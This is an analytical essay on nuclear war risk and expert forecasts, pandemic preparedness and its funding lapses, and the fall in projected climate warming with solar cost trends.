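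In that model, 44 times as many weapons cause only about 21 times as much hunger, even though each weapon is several times more powerful, so the first hundred do a disproportionate share of the damage. The largest case uses fewer than half of today's stockpiled warheads, so the reductions since 1986 have not ruled it out. If these estimates are right, governments would have to cut their stockpiles much further before most of humanity could survive the worst possible war.

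They may be wrong. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same 100-weapon war in 2018 and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove, so the climate hardly changed. Supporters of the nuclear winter hypothesis objected that the team had modelled the fires on a fairly sparse American suburb, which holds less to burn than a dense South Asian city. The result depends on how much of a city burns and how high the smoke rises, and there is little direct evidence about either. Xia and colleagues also assumed that countries would stop trading food, which would make famine worse but is plausible after a nuclear war.

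### What the experts think could be done

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates of the probability of nuclear war and of what might reduce it. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two surveys, which ran between March and August 2024. The main question was the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

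The median expert put this at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. A comparison group of 401 members of the public gave 10%. Experts and superforecasters each disagreed widely among themselves. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%.

Participants then estimated how far each of six policies would reduce the risk, and how likely governments were to adopt it, first with no extra help and then if a non-profit group had $500 million to campaign for it:

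| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance with $500 million, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Reviews of how an accidental or mistaken launch could happen ("failsafe reviews") | 20% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Joint risk assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 30% |
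| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 10% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Treaty to stop producing material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 6.5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | | |

The median expert therefore thought that six fairly undramatic measures could halve the risk. But nobody expected all six to happen. If the measures were independent of each other, the experts' median estimates would imply about a 1 in 700,000 chance that governments adopt all six. The true chance must be higher, because better relations between the great powers would make every measure more likely, but it can hardly exceed the 5% given to the least likely one. As a group, the experts were optimistic that the measures would reduce the risk if adopted, but doubted that governments would adopt them.

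Funding seems to have a modest effect. If $500 million raises the chance of a crisis network from 15% to 25%, and the network would cut the risk by a quarter, the expected cut in risk is about 2.5%. Williams and colleagues warn against calculating cost-effectiveness from this estimate, because their question covers both a war that kills 11 million people and one that kills billions, and preventing the largest wars may account for most of the benefit.

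The median participant thought summits between adversaries would make no difference to the risk, which is a reason not to expect much from the Shenzhen declaration by itself. The 25 experts who considered a successor to New START thought it would reduce the risk by 20%, and gave it a one-in-five chance of happening. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk, and fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. Avoiding a war between nuclear powers therefore matters far more than a good treaty, though the treaty is still worth having.

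These figures are all rough, partly because hardly any participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, and most worked in universities and think tanks rather than governments or armed forces. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint, so specialists who believe that stronger arsenals prevent war had few to favour. More experienced experts also expected less from the policies.

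More fundamentally, nobody has shown that people can forecast events like nuclear war. Most of the evidence for skilled forecasting comes from questions that resolve within about six months, and forecasts of nuclear war have no useful track record. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, 79 security specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None came, but that is only weak evidence against them, since their median implied an 80% chance of no attack. Disagreement can at least be measured, and Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that compared forecasters with subject experts partly to gauge how uncertain the forecasts are. The much wider gaps among the experts themselves are perhaps more worrying than the gap between 1% and 5%.

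### Achievement or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and people disagree about how much credit anyone deserves for that.

One explanation is deterrence, which holds that leaders don't attack if they expect to be destroyed in return. This is consistent with the United States and the Soviet Union never fighting each other directly in four decades of hostility. But it doesn't explain why nuclear powers accepted defeat by countries without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of that restraint to a "nuclear taboo", a norm that developed after 1945 and led leaders to treat nuclear weapons as different in kind from conventional ones. If she is right, the norm is an achievement, and each year without nuclear use helps maintain it.

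Some evidence suggests that the taboo is weaker than it looks. In experiments published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war with Iran to samples of Americans, and a majority approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it would spare American soldiers a deadly invasion. Approving of a strike in a survey is very different from ordering one, but the results suggest that public opinion would not necessarily hold a president back. Official policies can loosen as well. In 2024 Russia widened the circumstances in which it would consider nuclear use to include some attacks by non-nuclear states backed by a nuclear power, as Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026) describes.

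Those who credit luck point to near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of President Kennedy's advisers pressed him to invade the island. They did not know that nuclear warheads for short-range weapons were already there, to be used against an invasion. On this view, luck rather than the system prevented a war, and one could have started under a different president or if events that week had gone worse.

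Supporters of deterrence can answer that there were good reasons the near misses did not lead to war. In 1979 officers followed procedure and checked the sensors before doing anything irreversible, and in 1962 fear of nuclear war made Kennedy cautious. This argument is fair but limited, because a check that has worked ten times may still fail one time in fifty.

Eighty years without a nuclear war are good evidence against the most alarming estimates of the yearly risk, but very weak evidence that the risk is 0.1% rather than 1%. If the risk had been 5% a year, the probability of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been under 2%. At 1% a year it would have been 45%, and at 0.1% a year 92%, so the record favors 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. The difference between those two figures is important because, as Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* explains, even a low yearly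 risk accumulates for as long as the weapons exist.

The dispute matters less for policy than one might expect. Williams and colleagues asked participants to choose between statements about deterrence. The optimistic statement was that deterrence can be robust, given clear communications, tight command and control, and mutually assured destruction. A crisis network and failsafe reviews are meant to improve the first two of these conditions. Experts who thought deterrence robust ranked the crisis network about as highly as those who thought it fragile, and ranked failsafe reviews somewhat higher.

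### Fear and activism in the 1980s

Public concern has not followed the size of the danger very closely. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* traces how Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Tests moved underground, so people no longer had to think about fallout in their children's milk. Boyer gave several reasons for the loss of interest, including the Vietnam War and a feeling that the risk had diminished. This is probably the clearest case of complacency about nuclear weapons, because a partial success persuaded people that others were handling the problem while the superpowers kept adding to the world's arsenals.

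Fear of nuclear war returned around 1980, with the collapse of détente and Reagan's talk of military strength. In surveys of the time, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three on average, and people in Chicago at about one in two, but few of them did anything about it.

The Chicago figure comes from a 1983 study by Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw, who compared ordinary residents with antinuclear activists and with survivalists, people who prepare shelters and supplies. Activists tended to believe that citizens could prevent a nuclear war, whereas survivalists were more doubtful about prevention and more confident that a prepared person could survive one. Both groups took the threat seriously, so alarm alone does not explain why they responded differently. Their beliefs about what they could change seem to have mattered too.

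Other research supports this. *People's reactions to nuclear war*, a 1987 review by the psychologist Susan Fiske, concluded that active people had a stronger sense of political efficacy and thought about the issue more. Fiske did not find the general inaction unusual, since most people do little about most political issues. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell describes Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman's 1986 analysis of surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They found that "nuclear anxiety" combined concern and despair, which had different patterns of response, and that a teenager could have one without the other. Concern meant worrying often about nuclear war, and despair meant believing that annihilation was coming.

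These correlations cannot show that believing in prevention makes people act. Activism may create the belief, since someone who has spent a year organising meetings has reason to think they work and has met many people who agree. Political outlook could also produce both. A liberal who distrusted Reagan might join the movement and think a change of policy could prevent war, without either causing the other. The samples were also often small and unrepresentative. *The possibility of nuclear war* linked people's emotional responses to their estimate of the danger and their faith in citizens' efforts, but it relied on questionnaires from 67 women and 49 men with more education than the average American. Only six of its eleven hypotheses received even partial support.

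Experiments give better evidence, because the researcher decides who gets frightened. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* reports a University of Connecticut experiment in which arousing fear made women more inclined to activism and men less so. Differences like this between groups often fail to replicate, so it would be unwise to base a theory of sex differences on this one. But the result is evidence against any simple rule that fear mobilises people or that it paralyses them.

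On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, an American television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Researchers who questioned viewers generally found that the film made them think more about nuclear war and consider survival less likely, but changed their opinions on policy little. Some studies found that viewers were more willing to take antinuclear action, though it is easier to tell a researcher this than to act. The film's effect is also hard to isolate, because people chose whether to watch and the network followed it with a panel discussion by Henry Kissinger, Carl Sagan and others. Reagan saw the film before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country needed to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Many antinuclear campaigners had hoped viewers would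 draw a different lesson.

By then these campaigners had built one of the largest protest movements in American history. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal, known as the Nuclear Freeze, was easy to explain and gave frightened people something specific to ask for. In June 1982 perhaps a million people marched to Central Park in New York. That autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that put it on the ballot, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

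The Senate rejected the nuclear freeze, and it never became policy. In the 1984 presidential election, Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Reagan had by then softened his language, promised a missile shield and offered new arms talks, which opened in 1985. The freeze campaign lost members and donations, and in 1987 it merged with an older peace group. Some supporters gave up because they had lost, while others may have relaxed because negotiators were at work. No survey of the same activists over these years separates the two explanations, so the decline is poor evidence that hope makes people complacent.

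It is also unclear how much the movement achieved. It probably pushed Reagan towards negotiation, since the Freeze was gathering support in April 1982, when he first said publicly that a nuclear war cannot be won. But the number of warheads kept rising until 1986, and the big cuts depended on Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War.

Public attention then faded again. In *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, Lytle and Karl surveyed more than 1,500 Americans in two studies and found that most do not think about the possibility of a nuclear attack at all.

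## Pandemics: proven measures and lapses in attention

Infectious diseases break out every year, so we can see which defences work, whereas nobody can test a policy for preventing nuclear war. People can almost certainly reduce the risk of pandemics, but it is harder to explain why governments keep cutting back measures that have already succeeded.

### Smallpox

In 1966 smallpox infected 10 to 15 million people and killed 1.5 to 2 million, according to the Center for Global Development's *How do we know*. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. After two more years of searching, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

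Few people had expected smallpox to be eradicated. D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who ran the campaign, recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) that four earlier attempts to eradicate a disease had failed. The malaria attempt alone cost more than $2.5 billion. The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958, and WHO's members approved the idea by acclamation the next year, but they gave it little money and made little progress. In 1966, they argued for three days over a budget of $2.4 million a year for ten years and passed it with two votes to spare. WHO's own director-general thought eradication was impossible. Henderson called the ten-year plan "little more than a theoretical hope" at first, and he was not confident of success until 1975.

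The campaign initially aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every country. *Smallpox*, a history of the disease, explains that this did not work in the worst-affected countries, many of which had poor health services and no cold storage for vaccine. Henderson's teams added a method called surveillance and containment. Clinics reported cases every week, and two or three people went to each outbreak, vaccinated everyone nearby and looked for more cases. The method suited smallpox because the disease causes an obvious rash and has no animal host, so the virus dies out if everyone around each patient is immune.

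Henderson gave even more credit to better equipment. In 1967 perhaps 80% of the vaccine was seriously substandard. The campaign helped laboratories switch to a freeze-dried version that lasted a month at 37°C, and vaccinators used a new forked needle that needed only a quarter of the usual dose. They could learn to use it in 15 minutes and vaccinate 500 people a day. In India, where clinics reported cases too late, 130,000 health workers searched villages and eventually every house. The first searches found cases, sometimes hundreds, in places that had reported none, but India had its last case little more than 18 months later.

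The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1980, and the affected countries paid two thirds of it, according to WHO's *Statue commemorates smallpox eradication*. Henderson, quoted in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, thought most of these countries spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* cites an estimate that eradication avoids 1.5 million deaths a year in developing countries. If we count only one year of those deaths, the campaign cost $200 per life saved. Donors also saved money. The Center for Global Development calculates that the United States recoups its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

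### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in early January 2020. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes this as part of the reason vaccines came so quickly. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. Designing the new vaccines took only days, and most of the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing. Governments shortened this by paying for production before the trials had finished. The designers also knew which protein to target from years of research into two related viruses, SARS and MERS.

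Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modeled how many deaths the vaccines prevented. They fitted an epidemic model to the deaths in each of 185 countries, excluding China, then reran it without vaccines. Using officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year. Many countries miss a large share of deaths, so they also used excess mortality, the number of deaths above normal. That raised the estimate to 19.8 million, or 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

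The model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. They would probably have kept restrictions for longer, which would have saved some of those lives but caused great social and economic harm. Vaccines therefore probably prevented fewer than 19.8 million deaths, but the estimate also leaves out the benefit of lifting restrictions earlier.

Poor countries got much less of this protection. By December 2021, 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with under 4% in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues estimate that reaching WHO's target of 40% coverage in every country would have more than doubled the number of lives that vaccines saved in low-income countries. The average dose saved fewer lives there, probably because the people are younger. But rich countries could most easily have given up the last doses they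 used, many of which went to healthy young adults, while poor countries could have given their first doses to the old and sick.

### Why the risk remains

A vaccine against one virus may not protect against the next. Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* reports a hantavirus outbreak and an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026. Eradication is rarely an option. Influenza, for example, circulates in wild birds, so vaccination cannot eliminate it. When Henderson was asked in 2012 which diseases could be eradicated next, he named only guinea worm, a parasite whose eradication was already 13 years behind schedule.

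People can also cause outbreaks, by accident or on purpose. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of the disease after the virus escaped from a laboratory. The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradicating smallpox, later produced it as a weapon. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported rebuilding horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. Because eradication ended routine vaccination, most people alive today have never been vaccinated against smallpox, which makes a deliberate release more dangerous. Engineered pathogens may also be harder to defend against than natural ones, because an attacker can choose a disease that existing vaccines don't stop. AI may reduce the skill this takes.

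Defences against all these dangers need continual work. A catalogue of asteroids stays useful for decades after astronomers stop work, but vaccine stockpiles expire and a laboratory that loses its staff can't test anything. A country that stops paying for pandemic preparedness therefore soon has to start again.

### Panic and neglect

Public health specialists describe a cycle of "panic and neglect," in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and cut back once the danger fades. The United States has been through this cycle at least twice since 2001.

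After someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress gave states about $940 million through the government's main grant programme for public health emergencies. By 2020 it had cut the annual sum to $675 million, about half the original amount after inflation. When COVID-19 arrived, Congress spent tens of billions of dollars on emergency testing, contact tracing and vaccination. The White House proposed a $65 billion plan for future pandemics in 2021 and asked for $88 billion over five years in 2022, but Congress funded neither. By 2024 the regular grants had risen only to $735 million, which was worth less than the 2020 sum after inflation.

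The cuts went further in 2025. In March the US health department moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in grants left over from COVID-19, saying it would stop spending on "a non-existent pandemic that Americans moved on from years ago". A judge blocked the cuts in states that had sued. In May the department cancelled funding for a Moderna vaccine against bird flu, and in August it began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with the mRNA technology used against COVID-19. Some of the cancelled grants paid for work that was no longer needed, but the vaccine projects were meant to prepare for future outbreaks.

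International funding also rose and then fell. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that total health aid peaked at about $80 billion in 2021 and fell to about $39 billion in 2025. Most of that aid is not for pandemics, but it pays for many of the clinics and laboratories that would detect one. WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics, and then set up a Pandemic Fund in 2022. The fund raised about $2 billion in its first two years, roughly a tenth of the estimated need for that period.

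In May 2025 WHO's members set its budget for 2026 and 2027 at $4.2 billion, 21% below the original proposal, but agreed to raise their membership fees by 20%. The United States, long WHO's largest donor, left in January 2026. At a UN meeting that September, governments again stressed the need for sustained investment, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*.

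### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) offer an explanation for this kind of neglect. They combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in more than 3,000 American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings, to estimate how disaster spending affected the vote for the president's party.

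Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 a person increased the incumbent party's share of a county's vote by about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Preparedness was nevertheless the better investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending cost $6.7 million and was followed by about 0.105% less damage, or $49.4 million. That is $7.37 saved per dollar over one four-year election cycle. Because the benefits last longer than that, Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 per dollar, after allowing for interest and wear. The single-cycle figure has a wide margin of error, from under $2 to about $13. It is also an average for projects that governments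 chose to fund, so the next project would probably save less. The study covers floods, storms and fires rather than pandemics, so it is better evidence for the claim about voters than for any particular return on pandemic spending.

Even a prominent disaster raises interest in prevention only for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top priority. Asking for one priority rather than two would lower the figure somewhat, and some repairs had been finished, but the drop is still large. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the government began a project to improve the city's levees and planned to finish it by 1978. It was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

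*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports that 69% of 2,932 Americans surveyed in 2021 wanted the government to put preventing disasters ahead of relief, while 20% preferred relief. Most Trump voters agreed with the majority, and most also thought the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic before COVID-19. Support for prevention was still strong in a second survey in 2023, when the pandemic was less prominent. The paper disputes Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters are interested only in relief.

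People can support prevention in a survey without giving anything up, and the sample was not random. But Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures to fund disaster prevention pass about as often as other measures. The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but don't notice when a politician provides it. Relief often arrives as a cheque, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not money for things like clearing debris. But successful prevention can look like a response to a false alarm. Politicians may also misjudge what people want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes research in which legislators underestimated public support for preparedness.

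In the late 1990s the federal government ran a well-publicised programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the president's party gained about two percentage points more in their counties than elsewhere. The communities may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that voters reward preparedness they can see. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake hit the Seattle area. The programme later received some of the credit for limiting the damage there.

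### Why effort lapsed

Evidence that people can reduce the danger of pandemics was not enough to sustain urgency. Governments cut back on preparedness after 2021, even though vaccines had just saved millions of lives and the measures that worked were still available. The smallpox campaign suggests that confidence wasn't necessary either, since WHO members gave it little money when they approved it by acclamation and properly funded it only when many of them doubted it would work.

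This test is imperfect because some of the people making the cuts did not believe in the measures. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, justified ending the mRNA projects by claiming that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Others may have become complacent because the vaccines' success led them to believe that scientists could simply produce another one in the next pandemic. There is little evidence on how common that belief is among the officials who set budgets.

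Fatigue is another possible cause, since many people wanted to stop thinking about pandemics after years of restrictions. But fatigue can't explain the decline in preparedness grants between 2002 and 2020, when most Americans had made no pandemic-related sacrifices. It also fits poorly with the support for prevention that Gilens and colleagues found in 2023.

Political conflict clearly shaped the 2025 cuts and the American departure from WHO. It explains less about the earlier decline, which continued under presidents of both parties, or about Congress's failure to fund the White House's plans in 2021 and 2022, when the president's party controlled both chambers. Incentives explain the whole period better. A politician who funds preparedness bears the cost now, while the benefit may come decades later and go unnoticed. The smallpox campaign avoided much of this problem because its results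 were visible within a few years and donors could expect to stop paying for vaccination.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025, WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement to make preparedness less dependent on short-term politics. To reach agreement, they postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries should share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies develop from them. They missed the annex's original deadline of May 2026 and extended the talks to May 2027. Another round of talks in November 2026 ended without a finished annex, though members reaffirmed the new deadline, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries can't ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

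Richer countries want laboratories everywhere to upload new pathogen data quickly to a database that scientists can easily use, as happened in January 2020. Poorer countries remember how long they waited for vaccines after that. KBIA reports that they want guaranteed access to the resulting products, and that some would restrict the database to users who register and sign contracts with WHO. The agreement already sets a goal for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their production available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it donated and the rest at affordable prices. The annex has to specify who must sign up and on what terms.

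Influenza provides a precedent. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu viruses and manufacturers promise WHO some of their vaccines and drugs. The agreement took four years to negotiate and covers only influenza.

Observers disagree about how badly the current talks are going. Suerie Moon, a global health specialist in Geneva, told KBIA that the agreement was in "continued limbo" and the mood sombre. Writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that wants firm guarantees for poorer countries, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, described the same September meeting as calm and slowly converging, and reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush. Poorer countries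 have reason to hold out because their bargaining power is greatest before they agree to share pathogens, and they have seen how quickly rich countries' generosity fades after an outbreak. But until the annex is finished, neither side has the protection it wants if another pandemic begins.

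## Climate change: how far expected warming has fallen

Progress on climate change is easier to track than pandemic preparedness, which nobody can judge until a pandemic arrives. Researchers regularly estimate how much warmer than in pre-industrial times the world will be in 2100 if governments keep their present policies. In 2015, when countries adopted the Paris Agreement, Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research institutes, put this at about 3.6°C. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) lowered the figure to 2.6°C, and the 2026 update raised it to 2.7°C. The Paris goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C.

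The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) makes similar projections in its yearly Emissions Gap Report, and Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the latest ones:

| What governments do | Climate Action Tracker, 2026 (range) | UNEP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep current policies | 2.7°C (2.2–3.4) | 2.8°C |
| Meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C (2.1–3.2) | 2.6°C |
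| Also meet their long-term targets | 2.1°C (1.7–2.6) | 2.1°C |
| Do everything they have announced | 1.9°C (1.5–2.4) | |

UNEP's first figure may be a little higher than Climate Action Tracker's because UNEP usually gives the level that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker gives a middle estimate. The difference of 0.6°C or more between the first and third rows depends on promises that mostly fall due around mid-century, after today's leaders have left office.

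Almost all of the improvement in projected warming for 2100 had come by about 2020, and the projections have barely changed since. When countries signed the Paris Agreement, warming was projected to cross the 1.5°C limit around 2045, but the EU's climate service now expects that in 2029, according to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances*. The crossing date could move closer even as the projections for 2100 improved because it depends mainly on past emissions and the recent pace of warming, while the 2100 projections depend mostly on future emissions.

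### Have emissions peaked?

Global greenhouse gas emissions have probably not peaked yet, though they may be close. Total emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂). Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that this was about 0.16 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference too small to show which way emissions are heading. Emissions growth has clearly slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016.

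The Global Carbon Budget is a yearly count of CO₂ emissions, but not of other greenhouse gases, by an international team of scientists. The 2026 edition projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026, the first drop since the pandemic year of 2020, with a margin of error from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. In We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026), Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the work, attributes about half of the drop to the war in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised the price of oil. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that total CO₂ emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

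Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) lists earlier small falls in emissions in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, each of which came with an economic or political shock and ended when the shock passed.

Another, more durable change is the growth of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles. The Global Carbon Budget team estimates that this growth avoided about 500 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2026, offsetting two thirds of the increase that rising energy demand would otherwise have caused. Clean technology is therefore slowing the growth of emissions but can't yet reverse it. Emissions may have peaked in China, which produces 32% of the world's fossil CO₂. They were nearly flat for two years and should fall by 0.9% in 2026, while India's emissions should rise by 4.4%.

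### How much of the fall was real

People often describe a bigger improvement than the one since 2015, from a world heading for four or five degrees of warming to one heading for less than three. That comparison usually starts from RCP8.5, one of four scenarios that climate modellers adopted around 2011 so that different teams could run their models on the same inputs. The 8.5 is the extra heating by 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. RCP8.5 leads to about 4.3°C of warming by late in the century, partly because it assumes that coal use will grow about fivefold.

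The RCP8.5 scenario was meant to represent the high end of what might happen without any climate policy, but many later studies called it "business as usual", and newspapers reported their results as forecasts. In a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this was misleading, because coal use was no longer growing the way the scenario required. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year by pointing out that total CO₂ emissions since 2005 had matched it to within about 1%. That match is weak evidence about 2100, because the scenarios differ only slightly in their early decades and RCP8.5's extreme warming comes from coal burned much later. RCP8.5 is still useful for testing whether a dam or a sea wall would survive a very bad outcome. The scientists who designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models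 judged emissions that high to be implausible and left them out.

Of the 1.6°C difference between 4.3°C and 2.7°C, the first 0.7°C comes from replacing an extreme scenario with a forecast, because Climate Action Tracker's estimate for the policies of 2015 was already 3.6°C. Some of that 0.7°C also reflects progress made before the Paris Agreement, since the modellers who dropped the scenario cited climate policy and cheaper renewables among their reasons. Other critics argued that so much coal was never going to be burned, in which case the scenario was an error.

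The remaining 0.9°C is at most the progress made in the decade since Paris, and some of it also comes from changes in methods and data. Climate Action Tracker cautions that its methods and historical data have changed over the years. The small drop in its estimate in 2025 came largely from a new way of extending China's emissions to 2100, and the small rise in 2026 came mostly from updated data. UNEP's estimate for current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in a single year, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that fall to changes in method. UNEP also starts from a lower figure, 3 to 3.5°C at the time of Paris, which would make the total fall only 0.2 to 0.7°C. A fair guess is that 0.5 to 0.75°C of the popular 1.6°C figure is real progress and that the rest is mostly due to corrected forecasts.

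Even the genuine part of the fall had several causes, some of which had little to do with the climate, such as the end of China's construction boom and the cheap natural gas that displaced coal in the United States. Policy also contributed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, concluded in 2022 that particular laws and taxes were avoiding at least 1.8 billion tonnes of emissions a year. A broader estimate put the figure at 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, about a tenth of the world's emissions.

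Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) reports UNEP's estimate that recent American policy reversals will add 1.5 billion tonnes to the world's emissions in 2035 and 0.1 to 0.2°C to projected warming. If one country can undo that much by changing its policies, policy must have been responsible for a good deal of the fall in expected warming. But nobody has cleanly separated the effect of policy from that of cheaper technology, because governments paid for much of the technology's early growth.

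### Why solar power became cheap

For many manufactured goods, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Engineers call this a learning curve, and write it as

*C* = *C*₀ × (*Q* ÷ *Q*₀)^(−*b*)

where *C*₀ is the cost when total production is *Q*₀, *C* is the cost once it has reached *Q*, and *b* sets how steeply the cost falls. For solar panels, total installed capacity serves as the measure of production. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling, every doubling multiplies it by 0.8. Ten doublings multiply it by 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, so a panel that once cost $100 now costs about $11. Meanwhile capacity has grown 1,024-fold.

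Solar panels have followed this pattern for decades. Their inflation-adjusted price fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while capacity doubled about 21 times. The price fell by an average of roughly 24% per doubling, and a line fitted through all the years gives about 20%.

Early doublings of solar capacity require the fewest new panels. Going from one megawatt to two takes one more megawatt, while the tenth doubling takes 512. But early buyers also pay the highest prices, and few would have paid them without a special reason. The first customers needed power for satellites. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese manufacturers then expanded with government support. Later buyers benefited from this government spending.

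This account assumes that production makes panels cheaper. But cheaper panels also attract more buyers, and research might have cut the cost over time regardless of how many panels were bought. These explanations are hard to tell apart because solar production grew at a fairly steady rate, so time and experience increased together. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer separated the two by studying American weapons production in the Second World War, when the military's needs rather than low prices determined how much factories made. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time. If solar panels are similar, subsidies greatly sped up the fall in price, but some of it would have happened anyway.

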